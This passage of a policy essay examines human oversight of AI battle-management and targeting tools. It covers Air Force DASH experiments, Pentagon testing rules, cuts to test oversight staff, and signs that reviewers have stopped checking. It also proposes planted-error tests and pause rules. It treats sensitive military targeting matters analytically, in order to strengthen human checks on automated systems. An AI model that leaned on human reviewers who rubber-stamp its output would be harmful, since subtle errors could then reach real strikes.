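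Breaking Defense reported that the tools helped crews find three times as many valid solutions in the first experiment, and that the Air Force's initial analysis found machine errors "on par with human error."

For DASH 2, held that summer, six industry teams and one military team had two weeks to write software that matched weapons to targets. The developers watched crews work unaided, then built and revised their tools. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the final demonstrations compared people working alone with people using the software on speed, quantity and quality. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In the official account, the software was as accurate as people, but in one case only 70% of its recommendations were valid, and one adjustment to the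 algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The AI tools wrote ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff wrote three in 16 minutes. But some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. He concluded that a person would have to check the plans "for the foreseeable future".

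Checking 6,000 solutions at one minute each would take 100 hours, and if 70% were valid, 1,800 would be invalid. In practice a crew would consider only a few of the roughly 300 solutions to each problem, so the test that matters is whether it can avoid the invalid ones. A crew that chose at random would pick an invalid solution three times in ten.

DASH 3 followed in September with American, Canadian and British operators. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, that the AI tools wrote plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People working without the tools typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

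The contrast is less dramatic than it looks because it compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, gave other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen stressful problems outside the operators' normal training, and one participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the 97% tool had reformatted all the briefing data so its software could read it. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

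The published accounts don't give how often operators noticed that a machine's plan was wrong. An Air Force laboratory collected data on performance, workload and teamwork during DASH 2, so the Air Force may know. Henley reports that trust grew, and quotes an initially sceptical lieutenant who came to see some outputs as "about 80% solutions" worth building on. Growing trust is reasonable if a tool is right 97% of the time, but alarming at 70%. It is also unclear whether people who wrote valid plans only half the time could recognise a subtly invalid one, although judging a plan is often easier than writing it. The Air Force planned more experiments for 2026 and could test this by inserting 59 bad plans into the tools' output.

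### What American rules require

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, in which users try a system under realistic conditions. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves its expected limits, and how well they can "recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors". Each programme needs a strategy for evaluating the human-machine team and a plan for monitoring the system after fielding. Testers also keep a set of data that developers never see, which may contain erroneous inputs.

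This comes close to requiring a planted-error test. But the manual appears to set no minimum catch rate, so testers could comply by recording that a team stops 40% of errors. The manual also excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature, so it apparently would not cover the chatbot that American forces reportedly used to identify targets in Iran.

Testers also lack agreed measures of human-machine teaming. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for testing during development, lists calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the things to test. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), published seven months later, says that its measures of such teams "are not yet comprehensive or mature". Testers can't use the software's accuracy instead, because technical measures may not track how a system performs in operations,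 as the think tank CNAS (2025) points out.

The office that wrote the manual, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has also shrunk. It oversees these tests, while the services' own agencies carry them out. In the May 2025 Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth ordered cuts to functions he described as redundant and non-essential. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), it was back up to 45 by September 2025.

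The office now oversees fewer weapons too. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* gives 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in 2025. Breaking Defense treats 173 as the number before the removals, which is hard to reconcile with the 237 or more listed in each of the previous four years. Some programmes left the list for harmless reasons, such as completed testing or cancellation. Even with fewer programmes, the figures imply a rise from 2.5 programmes per civilian to 3.8. These ratios are only a rough guide, because the staff counts include administrators and leave out military officers.

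The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the effects of the changes in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It found that they had streamlined some processes but limited the depth and breadth of oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had more programmes to cover, some in fields they didn't know, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. They also feared that the services might use a fast-track route for buying weapons to avoid some tests. In its letter to Congress, GAO asked whether the law should explicitly require oversight of fast-track programmes.

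Hegseth argues that the Pentagon should "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Troops are indeed in danger while they wait years for a weapon. But his argument is stronger for an engine that fails visibly than for a human check, because a supervisor who has stopped checking still gives the same approvals as before.

Pressure to field weapons faster continues. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quotes the White House's order to rewrite the autonomous-weapons policy so as to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The Pentagon has said little about which weapons go through the policy's review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders may therefore struggle to judge how the new policy affects testing. A bill described in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI,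 Autonomous Weapons Rules* would instead tighten the rules by setting test criteria and requiring records of the data and logic behind each target selection.

### Warning signs in service

A unit that passes a test in March may have new software, a longer list and half its reviewers by June. Approval logs can't prove that a check works, but they can give early signs that it has stopped working:

| Sign | Example | Possible innocent explanation |
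|---|---|---|
| Review times shrink | The typical review falls from ten minutes to four in a month | Easier targets or a better display |
| Approvals come in batches | 40 approvals in the last five minutes of a shift | Reviewers check first and enter decisions later |
| Overrides fall close to zero | Three stops per 1,000, when tests led the unit to expect 57 | More accurate software |
| Reviewers can't give reasons | An hour after approving a building, the reviewer can't name the evidence | Many similar cases that day |

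Asking reviewers for their reasons is probably the hardest of these checks to fake. An officer could pick 20 approvals a week at random and ask each reviewer what they looked at and what would have changed their mind. Someone who opened the photograph can usually describe the building, while someone who didn't tends to repeat the software's summary.

The innocent explanations can be tested too. If overrides have fallen because the software has improved, a thorough second review of a random sample should find fewer errors. But at the 1.3% rate in the worked example, rechecking 200 approvals would find only two or three real errors, too few to distinguish a good month from a bad one. Units therefore need to keep planting errors after the weapon enters service.

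### When to pause

Commanders should write down what will trigger a pause before operations start, because during a campaign there will always be a reason to carry on. One possible rule is to plant ten errors a month and pause if reviewers miss four or more. A team that still catches 90% of errors would trigger a pause by chance only about 1% of the time, while a team that had slipped to 40% would trigger one about 95% of the time. The rule is poor at detecting smaller declines. A team that had slipped to 70% would avoid a pause about two months in three, so the unit should also add up results over several months.

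Some events should trigger a pause even without statistical evidence. These include a software update that nobody has tested with the reviewers, nominations arriving faster than the tested rate, and reviewers losing their outside source of information. A confirmed strike on a school or hospital should stop attacks on similar targets until someone has searched the list for the same error.

A headquarters can pause without stopping the war, by going back to the tested pace or setting aside only the kind of target on which reviewers are failing. The Pentagon's manual already tells testers to support ways of reverting to an earlier version or a safer mode. An air-defence battery under missile attack can't safely switch off its automation, so its commander may have to wait until the raid ends. The decision to pause should rest with someone whose performance isn't judged by the number of targets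 attacked.

### Cost, secrecy and cheating

The test takes 242 hours and also trains the reviewers. Armed forces short of analysts may still object to it, but a force that can't spare ten reviewers for a week before fielding the software probably won't have enough of them in a war. Ten planted errors a month add less than two hours of reviewing.

The need for secrecy is a stronger objection. An enemy who learned that reviewers miss a certain kind of error could exploit it, for instance by making a clinic look like a command post so that the force attacks it and discredits itself. Testers can classify the details and still report them to legislators with the right clearance. They could tell the public who ran the test and whether the unit met a stated minimum, which reveals little to an enemy.

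People will also try to beat the test. Reviewers who suspect a test may stop anything doubtful, but this will sharply raise their false-stop rate. They may learn to recognise planted files by an odd date or format, so testers need to build the files from real records and vary who writes them. A commander who wants a good score could ask for easy errors, which is a reason to let an outside examiner choose them. If reviews take ten minutes during announced tests and two minutes otherwise, the examiner should discard the results of the announced tests.

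The most serious danger is that a planted error reaches live operations. If a reviewer approves a fake nomination, a real building could be bombed. Replaying last week's list on a separate system avoids this but is less realistic. A unit that plants errors in a live list needs software that removes them before the list reaches the commander, and a second person who holds the answer key and confirms the removal. Testers should alter only copies of records, because a false "barracks" label left in the main database could get people killed years later. Nobody should feed false tracks to an air-defence crew whose launchers can fire, because near Karbala in 2003 a track with no missile behind it led to a pilot's death. Crews should instead be tested in a simulator or on disconnected equipment while another crew keeps watch.
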